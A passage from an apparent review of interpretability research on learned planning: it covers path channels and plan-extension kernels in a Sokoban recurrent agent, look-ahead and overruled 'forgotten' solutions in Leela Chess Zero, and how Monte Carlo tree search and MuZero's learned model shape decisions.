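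When the researchers decoded the whole board at once, the directions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, sometimes with a step missing. The routes developed over successive passes. Some grew forward from a box, others grew backward from a target, and several grew at once. This resembles bidirectional search, which is often efficient because two short searches that meet in the middle tend to examine fewer possibilities than one long search.

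The network revised some of its planned routes. In one example, it first planned an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. In another, it switched the target it had planned for a box. Bush and colleagues take this as evidence that the network evaluates its plans, but this evidence comes from examples they interpreted by eye.

To measure the improvement directly, they held the agent still for five steps in 1,000 episodes, which gave the network 15 extra passes, and decoded the plan after each pass. The decoded plan increasingly matched what the agent later did. Because the plan was compared with the agent's own later actions, this result shows that it became more settled, but not necessarily better.

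### Editing the plan

Bush and colleagues edited the agent's plan to find out whether the agent uses it. They designed 25 levels with a short and a long route for walking to the boxes, and 25 with a short and a long route for pushing a box to a target. They then rotated and reflected these to make 200 levels of each type. When the plan was not edited, the agent took the short route.

The researchers steered the agent with the vectors that the probes use to detect the five answers. They added the "never" vector along the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made the same edits with random vectors of similar size.

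| Layer edited | Agent redirected | With random vectors | Box redirected | With random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probes' vectors worked much better than random ones, especially in the third layer. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the decoded plan also switched to the long route, so the edits altered more than the next move. But results for random vectors varied widely, with standard deviations above 30 percentage points in the agent tests, so some of them must have worked quite often. When there are only two routes, almost any edit that keeps the agent off one makes it take the other.

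The 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues includes a harder test, on 24,000 positions from difficult levels that nobody had designed for the purpose. They changed a square's activations h to

h′ = h + max(0, α − p·h) p/‖p‖²

where p is the probe's vector and α the score they wanted the probe to give. This is the smallest change that raises the score to α. Editing the planned direction of a box had the intended effect 49.3% of the time, but editing the planned direction of the agent worked only 7.1% of the time.

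Some edits failed because the agent seldom followed one that would have trapped a box against a wall. The researchers therefore also counted how often at least one of the other three directions worked without such a trap. By this measure, the success rates were 82.5% for boxes and 20.7% for the agent. The plan thus seems to consist mainly of routes for boxes. This is not apparent from the handmade levels, where redirecting the agent was easier. Once the researchers stopped imposing a poor plan, the network usually formed a better one and the agent followed it.

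### When planning appears during training

Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. For each copy, they measured how well probes could decode the plan and how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels the agent solved when given five extra steps to think. The two measures were strongly correlated, and the agent did not reliably benefit from extra time until the plan was fairly easy to decode. This correlation would be weak evidence by itself, because many abilities improve early in training, but the editing experiments give independent evidence that the agent acts on the plan.

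The 2024 study covered a longer training run. Most of the benefit from extra thinking time appeared within the first 70 million training steps, and the benefit grew slightly until about 200 million. After that, it held steady on hard levels and slowly declined on medium ones. The researchers speculate that the network had become better at judging when a medium level needed more thought, so forcing it to wait helped less.

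### The channels that hold the plan

A probe mixes all of a square's activations, so it does not show which of them hold the plan. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that no probe is necessary, because individual channels already represent planned movements. A "box right" channel, for example, is strongly active at each square from which the agent will push a box to the right. (In some channels the sign is reversed.)

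They inspected all 96 channels by hand and classified 59 as path channels. Of these, 20 represent box movements, 10 represent agent movements, and 29 combine several directions. Of the other 37, 8 extract the next move, 8 mainly mark target positions, and 21 have no clear meaning.

Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and others cover 10 to 50 steps ahead. This lets the network plan for two boxes that must cross the same square in different directions. The later push stays in a long-term channel until the agent has made the earlier one, and then moves to a short-term channel.

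To test their classification, Taufeeque and colleagues set the previous values of a group of channels to zero and let the network recompute them from the picture of the board and the remaining channels. The zeroed channels could still respond to the current board, but they could no longer carry a plan from one step to the next.

| Channels erased | Number | Drop in solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| All path channels | 59 | 57.6% |
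| A random selection of path channels | 37 | 41.3% |
| All other channels | 37 | 10.5% |

The random selection is needed because erasing more channels could do more damage whatever they contain. With equal numbers erased, losing path channels was about four times as harmful as losing other channels. But erasing the other channels still caused a substantial drop of 10.5%, so the agent must also depend on some memory outside the path channels.

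Editing the channels directly also controlled the agent better than editing through probes. In tests at 10,000 positions, editing the box-movement channels changed the agent's move 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for the earlier probe. Editing the agent-movement channels changed it 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7%. The researchers think the probes also relied on channels that correlated with the plan but did not influence the agent's moves. They attribute the lower score for the agent-movement channels to the test positions, because those channels matter only when the agent is not pushing a box.

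### How routes grow and retreat

The network builds its routes with kernels, the small grids of weights through which the channels influence one another. Kernels that respond to the picture start short segments next to boxes and targets. Other kernels, which the paper calls plan extension kernels, then lengthen these segments.

Suppose a(x) is the activation of a "box right" channel at position x in a row. In simplified form, a forward kernel adds w·a(x − 1) to a(x), so a push to the right at one square makes another more likely at the next. A backward kernel adds w·a(x + 1), which extends a route from the target back towards the box. Turn kernels pass activation between channels for different directions, such as from "down" to "right". Their weights are smaller, so a route usually continues straight until something blocks it.

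These kernels encode that a push moves a box one square, so they form part of a world model, although training never required the network to predict the board.

Walls produce negative activations, which stop a route from growing through them. The same kernels spread these negative values. If w were 0.5, an activation of +1 would add 0.5 to the neighbouring square, and an activation of −2 would subtract 1. A dead end therefore weakens the square before it, then the one before that, until another branch can replace this one.

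The researchers followed this process on a 20 × 20 board. A route growing backward from the target went straight on at a fork, turned when it met a wall, and then ran into a second wall. Negative activation spread from the second wall back to the fork, and the route took the other branch until it met the route growing from the box. When the researchers made the activations at the second wall positive, the network planned a route straight through it.

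They then repeated this intervention on positions from 512 levels in which part of a route had suddenly weakened next to a negative square. Making the negative square positive prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9% for short-term ones. They suggest that negative values in the short-term channels also have other functions, such as keeping boxes out of traps and settling the choice between routes.

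### A board with two equally short routes

On one of their test boards, the agent can get a box to its target by pushing it down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes are equally short. The network settles on one of them as follows:

1. By the second pass before the first move, both routes are already visible in the path channels. "Box down" and "box right" have similar activations at the box's square.
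2. Over the next few passes, extension kernels lengthen both routes from the box and from the target, and turn kernels take them around the corner.
3. Meanwhile, the two channels suppress each other at the box's square. "Down" reinforces itself slightly more than "right" does, and by the third pass before the second move it has won.
4. The extension kernels spread the result along the routes, which stabilizes the plan to push the box down first.

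Such a competition can turn a slight advantage into a clear decision. Suppose that at each pass, a channel's new activation is 1.5 times its own old value minus 0.5 times the other channel's. The gap between the two channels then doubles with every pass. If "down" starts at 0.50 and "right" at 0.48, after five passes "down" is at 0.81 and "right" is at 0.17.

When the researchers removed the kernels connecting the two channels, both routes remained active. This is a submodule conflict on a very small scale, since the two channels favour different pushes and researchers can identify the weights that determine which push is chosen. But both routes lead to the same target, so the conflict is only over how to reach it.

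The researchers also traced the competition through training. If s is the average weight from a channel to itself and c the average weight between channels for different directions, their measure is

(s − c) / (|s| + |c|)

The measure rose from about −1 to +1 by 19 million steps, less than 1% of the training run. They describe this as a rapid transition. But the measure reaches +1 as soon as s is positive and c is negative, however small both are, so the change looks more abrupt than it was. The weights kept growing for the rest of training.

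### Search or a set of heuristics?

A sceptic could say that the DRC has learned a large set of rules of thumb that happen to resemble planning. The 2024 study came close to this view. It distinguished having a plan from searching for one, and defined searching as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. It concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC does not search, because it found no sign of several plans at once and no value attached to each plan. The extra time a level needed was also unrelated to the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine.

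The 2026 paper, by some of the same researchers, supplies much of the missing evidence. Rival routes are active at the same time, and the extension kernels represent the effects of pushes. Negative activations eliminate routes that fail, and competition selects one of the remaining routes. The paper also compares the path-channel activations to a value function, because reaching a target strengthens a route and hitting a wall weakens it.

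The comparison with a value function is the weakest part of the reply. A route's activation does not estimate how much reward the route would bring, and it also depends on accidental differences between kernels, such as the slight advantage of "down". The network seems to search for routes but to choose between them by a fairly crude rule. Still, it is hard to maintain the strong form of the objection, that the network goes from the board to a good move without working out the steps in between. We would not expect such a network to plan a route through a wall when researchers changed the activations there.

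### A criterion that differs from the reward

The agent loses 0.1 reward with every step, so shorter routes give a higher total reward. The DRC usually picks short routes, but Taufeeque and colleagues found that its path channels do not represent a route's length. Routes grow only a few squares at a time, so a short one normally connects a box to its target first and then suppresses the others.

The researchers predicted that the network would choose a longer route if it had a head start. To test this, they wrote two unfinished routes into its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network completed both and kept the longer one. When the longer route was three squares short instead, the network kept the shorter one.

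This is evidence on the fourth rung of the ladder, although it comes from a single board. The researchers used the mechanism to predict a choice they would have been unlikely to find by watching ordinary games. The result also shows that training can produce a criterion nobody specified. Choosing the route that connects first usually agrees with the reward, much as heading for the corner agreed with reaching the coin in the grid.

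The paper goes further and presents the DRC as a mesa-optimizer, because it searches internally and its standard of success differs from the training reward, though the difference is harmless here. The DRC is a very limited optimizer. The kernels that start routes respond directly to boxes and targets, so researchers would probably have to change the weights to give it another kind of goal. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a post about an earlier network that led to the Sokoban work, acknowledges a similar limit. That network could connect any two points in a maze, which technically made it a learned optimizer, but its range of goals was too narrow to reveal much about more capable optimizers.

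### Larger boards

The DRC's final network accepts only boards of the size used in training. In the 2024 study, the researchers replaced it with a simple probe that reads the next move from the last layer, and the agent could then play on larger boards without retraining. In one collection of levels, it solved 221 of the 486 that were no larger than the training boards and 64 of the 484 that were larger in both dimensions. It also solved simple zigzag levels up to 15 × 15 squares but failed on every larger one, however long it had to think.

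The 2026 paper explains that the network failed because its kernels had learned weights suited to short distances, so activations faded as a route grew longer. Multiplying the weights that maintain the path channels by 1.2 let the network solve zigzag levels up to 25 × 25. Larger factors could make the activations chaotic and leave the plan stuck in a loop. Because the repair follows from the diagnosis, its success is good evidence for the mechanism, but it also shows that the learned procedure depends on the size of the training boards.

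### What remains unexplained

The researchers cannot explain the 21 unlabelled channels or the order in which the agent deals with boxes. The agent sometimes makes part of the plan for one box, turns to another and then comes back to the first, which saves walking. They do not know what determines when it switches. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle can also change the chosen plan for no apparent reason.

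The description of the kernels is also idealized. The clean patterns for extending a route appear in averages over many kernels, but most individual kernels differ from them, often by a shift or an extra square or two. The analysis also leaves out one of the two memory stores in each layer, although replacing that store's contents with average values lowered performance by about 21%.

The main features seem to recur across training runs. Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more DRCs separately and found short-term and long-term path channels and extension kernels in them. Most of the networks also showed the same competition between directions.

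Evidence from other agents is less detailed. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in DRCs that make either more passes per move or only one, in a DRC that plays a simplified Pac-Man, and in a ResNet that plays Sokoban. The 2024 study also found a plan that influences behaviour in a ResNet. A ResNet has no memory, so it must work out its plan again before every move. Nobody has traced its mechanism in as much detail as the DRC's.

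These are all convolutional networks that play on grids. Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge that a transformer, or a network trained on another game, might learn a different algorithm. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

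## Look-ahead in a chess network, and why it is sometimes overruled

The Sokoban networks are small and were trained for research. Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine built to win games, and its network is a much larger transformer. Researchers have found look-ahead in this network too, but they have also found thousands of positions in which a middle layer favours the winning move and the final output favours another.

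### A network trained to imitate search

Leela's network takes a chess position and outputs a probability for every legal move, along with the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. The studies here mostly examine the network without the tree search that the engine adds in competition. Even without search, a slightly smaller version has reached ratings above 2600 on the chess website Lichess, far higher than most amateurs' ratings.

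Jenner and colleagues explain that the network learned from the results of searches guided by an earlier model. A search visits promising moves more often than poor ones, and the network learned to predict each move's share of the visits. Training therefore rewarded it for predicting in one pass what a search finds after hundreds of visits.

The network has about 109 million parameters and 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14. Each of the 64 squares has its own list of 768 activations. In each layer, 24 attention heads first copy information between squares. Each head computes a 64 × 64 table of weights that determine how much each square takes from every other. The feed-forward part of the layer then processes each square separately. After the last layer, the network scores each move using only the activations of the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on.

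### Three tests for look-ahead

Jenner and colleagues needed positions in which simple rules of thumb would probably fail. They started with about 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best continuation. They discarded the puzzles that a network with only 390,000 parameters could solve, then those that Leela could not solve, which left about 22,500.

In these studies, a "move" is one side's turn, so the first and third moves are the player's and the second is the opponent's. In the main example, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. A network that looks ahead should use information about h4 when it chooses the knight move.

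For the first test, activation patching, the researchers needed altered boards. They generated a few hundred for each puzzle by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece to an empty square. They kept an alteration if it cut Leela's probability for the winning move to below 10% but lowered the small network's log-odds for that move by no more than 0.2. They also discarded alterations that made the position much better for the player. From the rest, they chose the one that changed the small network's output least.

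They then copied activations from the altered board into the original run, one square and one layer at a time. In the early layers, only the altered square mattered much. The target square of the third move (h4 in the example) became important in the middle layers, and the target square of the first move became important in the late layers. Patching the third move's target square at layer 10 produced the 1.88 drop in log-odds mentioned in the first section. Patching the most influential of the 61 unrelated squares lowered the log-odds by only 0.55 on average, even though the researchers chose that square separately for each puzzle.

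The second test examined how this information moves between squares. One attention head, L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12), often copies information from the third move's target square to the first move's. Setting the single attention entry for this pair of squares to zero lowered the log-odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles, enough to take a move from 50% to 18%. That is a large effect for one of the network's about 1.5 million attention entries. Setting the head's other 4,095 entries to zero all at once had much less effect.

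Other heads seem to compute the consequences of the third move. The researchers found 22 heads whose attention follows knight moves, 27 that follow bishop moves and 29 that follow rook moves. If the third move was a rook move, for example, the researchers blocked the rook heads from carrying information out of its target square. In 60% of the puzzles with longer continuations, this kind of blocking lowered the log-odds by at least 1.5. Doing the same in heads for the wrong type of piece had little effect.

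The third test was a probe modelled on L12H12. Given the first move's target square t, it assigns each square y the score

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_t) + c

where h is a square's list of activations, and U, V and c are learned in training the probe. The square with the highest score is the predicted target of the third move. After layer 12, the probe was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for probes trained on a network with random weights.

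These tests reach the second rung of the ladder and part of the third. The information is present, the network uses it, and researchers know one of the routes it takes, but they do not know how the network generates the third move. The results also apply only to a selected kind of position. In 83% of the puzzles, up from 47% before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the player has sacrificed a piece and the opponent captures it. In the remaining puzzles, most of the effects were weaker, and cutting the special entry in L12H12 had less effect than cutting all the others.

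### Longer and alternative lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth. Patching the fifth move's target square affected the first move in most types of puzzle. The seventh move seems to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead, because patching its target square had a small effect and a probe for it did only slightly better than one trained on a random network.

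To understand the variation, Cruz sorted puzzles by which moves share a target square. L12H12 mattered most when the opponent captured on the square the player had just moved to and the player then moved elsewhere. This pattern activated the same route whether it occurred at the start of the line or two moves later, and the head could carry information directly from the fifth move's square to the first move's square. L12H12 was more important in lines that end in checkmate, and a neighbouring head, L12H17, in other lines.

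Cruz also looked for signs that the network considers more than one line. Only 609 puzzles met the conditions, one of which was that two first moves each had a probability of at least 30%. Patching the third move's square in one line often raised the odds of the first move in the other. This suggests that the network represents both lines at once. It is weaker evidence that the network compares them, because the move probabilities must add up to 1, so anything that makes one candidate less likely tends to make the other more likely.

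Cruz acknowledges that these results do not show whether the network plans or has learned sophisticated pattern matching. The dependence on particular arrangements of squares fits either view. A general search procedure should not depend so heavily on whether two moves share a square, but a mechanism that worked the same way at different depths would be more than a list of memorised positions.

### Reading a move from every layer

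The tests so far involve positions that Leela gets right or nearly right. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) studies its mistakes. The researchers used the same network, though they put its size at about 95 million parameters, and examined which move it would choose if its computation stopped partway.

Their method is a form of the logit lens, which suits Leela because the network chooses from a fixed list of moves, much as a language model chooses from a vocabulary. Both parts of each layer add their results to the activations they receive and then rescale the sum. To read out layer 5, for example, the researchers do the following:

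1. Run the network as usual to the end of layer 5.
2. Set everything that the later layers would add to zero, but keep the rescaling.
3. Pass the activations of all 64 squares to the network's own final stage, which converts them into move probabilities.

The readout is therefore the output of a network with layers 6 to 14 switched off. Researchers sometimes instead train a separate decoder for each layer to predict the network's final output. Such a decoder would be of little use here, because training would penalize it for disagreeing with that output.

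A readout could still be meaningless if the final stage cannot decode activations from intermediate layers. To check, Sandmann and colleagues had the readouts play chess against one another. The readouts' ratings rose from 351 for the input alone to 993 at layer 5, 1,082 at layer 10, 1,670 at layer 13 and 2,268 for the full network, so each readout contains real knowledge of chess.

Until about layer 12, a layer's ranking of the moves has almost no correlation with the final ranking. In one puzzle, the readout began with queen moves, went on to captures and reached the winning knight sacrifice at layer 6. It then switched to a queen check and later to a quiet rook move, before settling on the sacrifice at layer 13. An early layer may therefore rank the right move first for quite a different reason from a late one.

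### The forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle "forgotten" if the winning move has the highest probability at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. They applied essentially the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, and also required the full network to assign more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the earlier moves had been played. This makes it more likely that the network can follow the winning line. The filters left 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solves, so forgetting is common in hard positions.

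In one forgotten puzzle, Black can force checkmate by taking on f1 with the queen. The table shows the probabilities of that move and the three that overtook it.

| Move | Layer 5 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes f1 (wins) | 66.5% | 88.3% | 30.6% | 5.8% |
| Queen to c8 | 0.01% | 0.07% | 2.4% | 37.0% |
| Queen to d7 | 0.02% | 0.3% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| Rook to d7 | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.9% | 13.3% |

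The three moves that overtook the winning one all lose. The network's value estimate is also wrong at this point, giving Black a 1.4% chance of winning. If the queen takes on f1, the estimate rises to 99.8%. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the estimate was higher after the winning move than after the move the network chose. The network can thus usually recognise the better position once it is on the board, but neither of its two outputs reflects the win beforehand.

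Of the dropped solutions in the forgotten set, 87.3% involve a sacrifice, and more than three-quarters begin with a check or a capture. In 68.3% of cases, the network instead chose a quiet move, one that is not a sacrifice, check or capture. The filters favour sacrifices, so these figures alone are weak evidence, but the pattern also appears in a general set of 10,000 puzzles, where 57% of forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, compared with 26% of solved ones.

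In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the winning move is on top after the attention part of the last layer, so the feed-forward part that follows must displace it. Only 3,781 of the forgotten puzzles, about 44%, have the winning move on top at the end of layer 13, the layer before. In about a fifth of forgotten puzzles, then, the last attention part restores the winning move just before the feed-forward part removes it again.

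### Look-ahead in the forgotten puzzles

Look-ahead still seems to occur in these positions. Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner and colleagues' three tests on them and found the same patterns, with somewhat smaller effects. The third move's target square was again unusually important in the middle layers. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In 61.6% of forgotten puzzles, cutting the single entry in L12H12 had a larger effect than cutting the other 4,095 together.

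In the puzzle with the queen capture, cutting this entry lowered the final probability of the winning move from 5.8% to 1.0%. The odds were

0.058/0.942 = 0.0616 before and 0.010/0.990 = 0.0101 after

so they fell by a factor of about 6.1, and the drop in log-odds is log 6.1, or about 1.81. The paper gives 1.79, which it calculated from unrounded probabilities. Most of the support left for the winning move therefore depended on this one connection.

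It is harder to show that look-ahead is what first put the winning move on top. In this puzzle, the capture was already the readout's top-ranked move at layer 0, with a probability of 45.7%, long before the layers where researchers have found look-ahead. Early-layer readouts favour captures in general, so they can be right by luck. Since a puzzle counts as forgotten if any intermediate readout is right, the network may never have computed a solution to some of the 8,648.

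Sandmann and colleagues addressed this with a stricter test. They counted look-ahead as present if patching the third move's target square had a larger effect than 95% of patches to random squares, which was true in 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles they could use for patching. In 2,068 of these puzzles, the winning move ranked first at layer 13. When they cut the entry in L12H12, the move no longer ranked first in 29.9% of the 2,068, compared with 9.8% when they cut all the head's other entries. Also cutting a similar entry in a second head raised the figure to 44.4%.

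These figures are lower bounds, because information about the third move can take other routes. They are strong evidence that the network sometimes computes the solution by look-ahead and then discards it, but they do not show that this happens in most of the puzzles. The paper's general statement that the model "computes the correct tactical solution but does not use it" therefore goes further than its evidence.

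### What training asked for

The network learned to match the results of search rather than to solve puzzles, so it would be right to give these sacrifices a low probability if searches usually missed them. To check this, the researchers ran the search from the original training procedure on every forgotten puzzle. The search gave the winning move 93.1% of its visits on average, and the most visits in 99.4% of puzzles. The readout from layer 13 was closer to the search results than the final output was in 77.5% of cases.

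If these positions had come up in training, the target would therefore have been to play the winning move, but they probably never did. As with the agents that learned to head for the corner, a tendency that worked in the training data persisted in unusual situations where it was wrong. Here, though, the tendency need not be a different goal, since a bad habit of judgement would produce the same mistakes.

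The last layer also improves play overall. It raises the network's rating by about 600 points, a gap at which the stronger side should score about 97%. In the solved set, the readout from layer 13 finds only 76.7% of the winning moves. Across both sets, the last layer solves about 5,500 puzzles that the layer 13 readout misses, and fails about 3,800 that the readout solves. Even an unbiased layer that corrected this many mistakes would introduce some of its own, so the forgotten puzzles do not by themselves show a competing tendency. The better evidence is that the new mistakes so often replace a sacrifice with a quiet move.

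### Steering against caution

Sandmann and colleagues propose that "safety priors" override the solution. "Safety" here means cautious chess, such as keeping the king sheltered and the pieces out of danger, rather than AI safety.

To measure caution, they used four terms from the hand-written evaluation in Stockfish 8, the program that also supplied concepts for the AlphaZero probes: the safety of the player's king, the vulnerability of the opponent's king, and the threats that each side makes. For a term c and a readout that gives each move m the probability π(m), they calculated

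Δc = Σ π(m) × [c after m − c before m]

Suppose a readout gives a probability of 0.6 to a quiet move that improves the player's protection against threats by 40 points, and 0.4 to a sacrifice that worsens it by 20. Then Δc is 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 20, or 16 points. If the probabilities were reversed, Δc would be 4 points.

The researchers averaged this measure over 10,000 positions from computer chess games. Early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king, while late layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player. This shift is only weak evidence of excessive caution, because late layers also play much better chess, and strong players protect their king more carefully than weak ones do.

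They therefore tested caution by steering. For each layer, they calculated the direction in which a small change to the activations would most increase Δc in the final output. They averaged this direction over the 10,000 positions and all 64 squares to get one vector of 768 numbers. They then added or subtracted a multiple of this vector on every square while the network solved puzzles.

The best result came from making the network put less weight on opponent threats at layer 13. On the general set, the network then solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved, raising its success rate from 88.6% to 92.5%. Because this was the best of many combinations of term, layer and strength, chance is likely to have inflated the result. To correct for this, the researchers repeatedly chose the strength using half the puzzles and tested it on the other half, where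 the success rate was almost the same. Random vectors did much worse.

They then removed the puzzles that the forgotten set shared with the general set and applied the same setting to the rest. Steering recovered 71.7% of them. This test is demanding in one respect, because these puzzles were not used to choose the setting or calculate the vector.

But steering the network towards aggressive moves should help with puzzles whose solutions are mostly aggressive, whatever caused the mistakes. The same steering also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved, so it does more than recover solutions the network had already found. These results also do not mean that the steered network would play better in full games, where most positions do not contain a winning sacrifice.

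Two further analyses make the researchers' explanation more convincing. In the first, they tested whether the vectors simply favour captures, checks and sacrifices. Stockfish terms that distinguish these moves more sharply tended to steer better, but the correlation was moderate (0.45 for recovering forgotten puzzles), and three of the four safety terms steered clearly better than the correlation predicts.

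In the second experiment, they steered the network at layer 2 towards moves that expose the opponent's king, which recovered 240 forgotten puzzles in the general set. The winning move's probability stayed close to normal until the end, and about three-quarters of the gain arose in the last layer. If steering had worked by producing a stronger solution, the probability should have risen throughout the later layers. The early push mainly weakened the last layer's tendency to remove the winning move, which is consistent with the explanation.

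### How well documented is the conflict?

Leela is probably the best-documented case of a submodule conflict that arose in training and affects the result. The competition between "down" and "right" in the Sokoban network is better understood, because researchers traced it to particular weights, but both routes led to the same target. In the chess puzzles, choosing the wrong option often forfeits a win.

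The evidence is causal and roughly meets the ablation test from the first section. Cutting the look-ahead route makes the winning move less likely, and switching off the last feed-forward part restores the winning move to first place in 63.4% of forgotten puzzles. However, the researchers selected those puzzles because the full network fails on them, so the second result is weak evidence of what that part does in other positions. The intervention is also imprecise, because this part has an unusually large output and does much more than discourage sacrifices.

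The description of one side as "caution" is less well supported. It depends on four terms that programmers wrote for another chess engine and that Sandmann and colleagues grouped under the heading of safety. The steering results show that directions related to these terms influence the choice, but not that the network has a separate component for caution. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot explain how the network implements the tendency. More decisive evidence would be particular units in the last feed-forward part whose removal restores the sacrifices without weakening the network's play in other positions.

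The broader claim that a learned algorithm need not determine behaviour is better supported, since a few thousand clear cases are more than enough for it. Someone who knew only about the look-ahead mechanism might well have wrongly predicted that Leela would take on f1 in the example. To predict the move correctly, they would also have needed to know what the later layers do with the mechanism's result. In full play, the engine's search corrects most of these errors. When it could examine 2,048 positions, it found the winning move in 99.1% of forgotten puzzles.

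Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks of different sizes and generations, so the phenomenon is not specific to one training run. But they ran their causal tests on only one network, and have not yet shown that look-ahead competes with caution in the others.

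## Systems with a built-in search or world model

The chess engine Leela finds some winning sacrifices that its network alone misses, because the engine searches before it moves. Programmers wrote the search procedure, so anyone can follow its steps and record the moves it considers. But the numbers that guide the search come from a trained network, and in some systems a network also predicts what each move will lead to.

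### How a search overturns the first choice

Leela, AlphaZero and many similar programs use Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position. The tree grows by one position in each round, called a simulation:

1. Select. Starting from the current position, follow the most promising moves until one leads to a position that is not yet in the tree.
2. Expand. Add that position to the tree.
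3. Evaluate. The network estimates the position's value and gives a probability for each move from it.
4. Back up. Update the average value and the visit count of every move on the path.

In the first step, the program picks the move with the highest score

score(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

where Q(a) is the average value found after move a so far, N(a) is the number of visits to that move, and N is the number of visits to all moves from the same position. P(a) is the probability the network gave the move before any search, known as the policy prior. The second term favours moves that the network likes but the search has seldom tried. The constant c is about 1.25 in the version that He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) give in *What model does MuZero learn?*

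Suppose a player can choose between move A, with a prior of 0.6, and move B, with a prior of 0.4. Values run from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win, and Q is 0 for a move the search hasn't tried. The position after A looks good, with a value of 0.6, but the opponent has a winning reply. Every position after B has a value of 0.7.

| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Move selected | Value of the new position |
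|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | A (higher prior) | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.50 | A | 0 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.71 | B | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 1.13 | B | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 1.03 | B | 0.7 |
| 6 | 0.86 | 0.98 | B | 0.7 |

B now has four visits and A has two, so the program plays B. The choice changed because the second simulation reached the opponent's reply and the network correctly evaluated the resulting position as lost. If the network had valued that position at 0.6 as well, A would still have led by four visits to two after six simulations.

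### Measuring disagreement between the parts

The prior, the values and the visit counts are available for every move, so researchers can measure how far the search departs from the network's first choice. He et al. add one visit to every move, convert the counts to shares, and take half the sum of the absolute differences from the prior. In the example, the shares are 0.375 for A and 0.625 for B, and the distance from the prior is 0.225 on a scale from 0 to 1. Such a gap is normal, because the network learns partly from it in training.

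Researchers can also replace one part of an agent and keep the rest. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) replaced the search in trained agents with a breadth-first search, which tries every action before it looks further ahead and ignores the prior. In Sokoban, an agent that took the action with the highest value after this search did much worse than one that followed the prior alone. The search used the game's true rules, so its predictions were correct and the errors had to come from the value function. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that these errors are larger for actions the agent seldom takes.

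The value function and the prior thus favoured different actions. This is a submodule conflict, but it arose from errors rather than rival goals. The conflict doesn't appear in ordinary use because the prior steers the search away from the actions whose values are wrong.

### Comparing MuZero's model with the real environment

The agents in that experiment were versions of MuZero, a system introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019). AlphaZero searches with the true rules of the game, whereas MuZero has to learn how its environment responds. One part of its network turns an observation into a list of activations called a hidden state. A second part takes a hidden state and an action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. A third part predicts each hidden state's value and the move probabilities.

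MuZero is trained to predict rewards, values and the results of its search, but not the next observation. Its hidden states therefore don't have to resemble the board or the screen, and a researcher who records the search tree gets a tree of unlabelled numbers.

He and colleagues tested the model by its predictions of reward. They trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a spacecraft and 20 to play Breakout. For a given sequence of actions, they calculated

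error = |(r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …) − (u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …)|

where the r's are the rewards the real environment gives and the u's are the rewards the model predicts. When the actions were those the agent would normally take, the predictions were almost perfect one or two steps ahead but became worse with every further step, even within the 5 or 10 steps for which MuZero had trained.

They then evaluated every possible sequence of eight actions on the cart, and of four in the other two environments. The less likely the agent was to take a sequence, the larger the model's error. Models from early in training also gave inaccurate evaluations of the better policies that the same agents later learned, at least for the cart and the spacecraft. A planner with such a model might reject a good plan because the model's training data included nothing similar.

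To test how much this matters for planning, the researchers replaced the prior with equal probabilities for all actions and the value network with random continuations inside the model, so that only the model could guide the search. This search worked well on the cart when it used the true environment instead of the model. With the learned model, it did much worse on the cart and failed completely in the other two environments. When the researchers restored the prior, the search stayed closer to familiar actions and its predictions were more accurate. He and colleagues conclude that the prior both saves time and keeps the search where the model is reliable.

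A planner's forecasts are least trustworthy for actions it has never taken, which limits what anyone can learn by querying it. Someone looking for a drive its designers did not intend would want the forecasts for those actions. The world-model theorems do not cover agents like these, which do not take goals as input.

### Turning hidden states back into boards

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained a decoder along with the agent to turn its hidden states into the boards or screens they stand for. They did this for 9 × 9 Go, three Atari games, and Gomoku, in which the first player to get five stones in a row wins.

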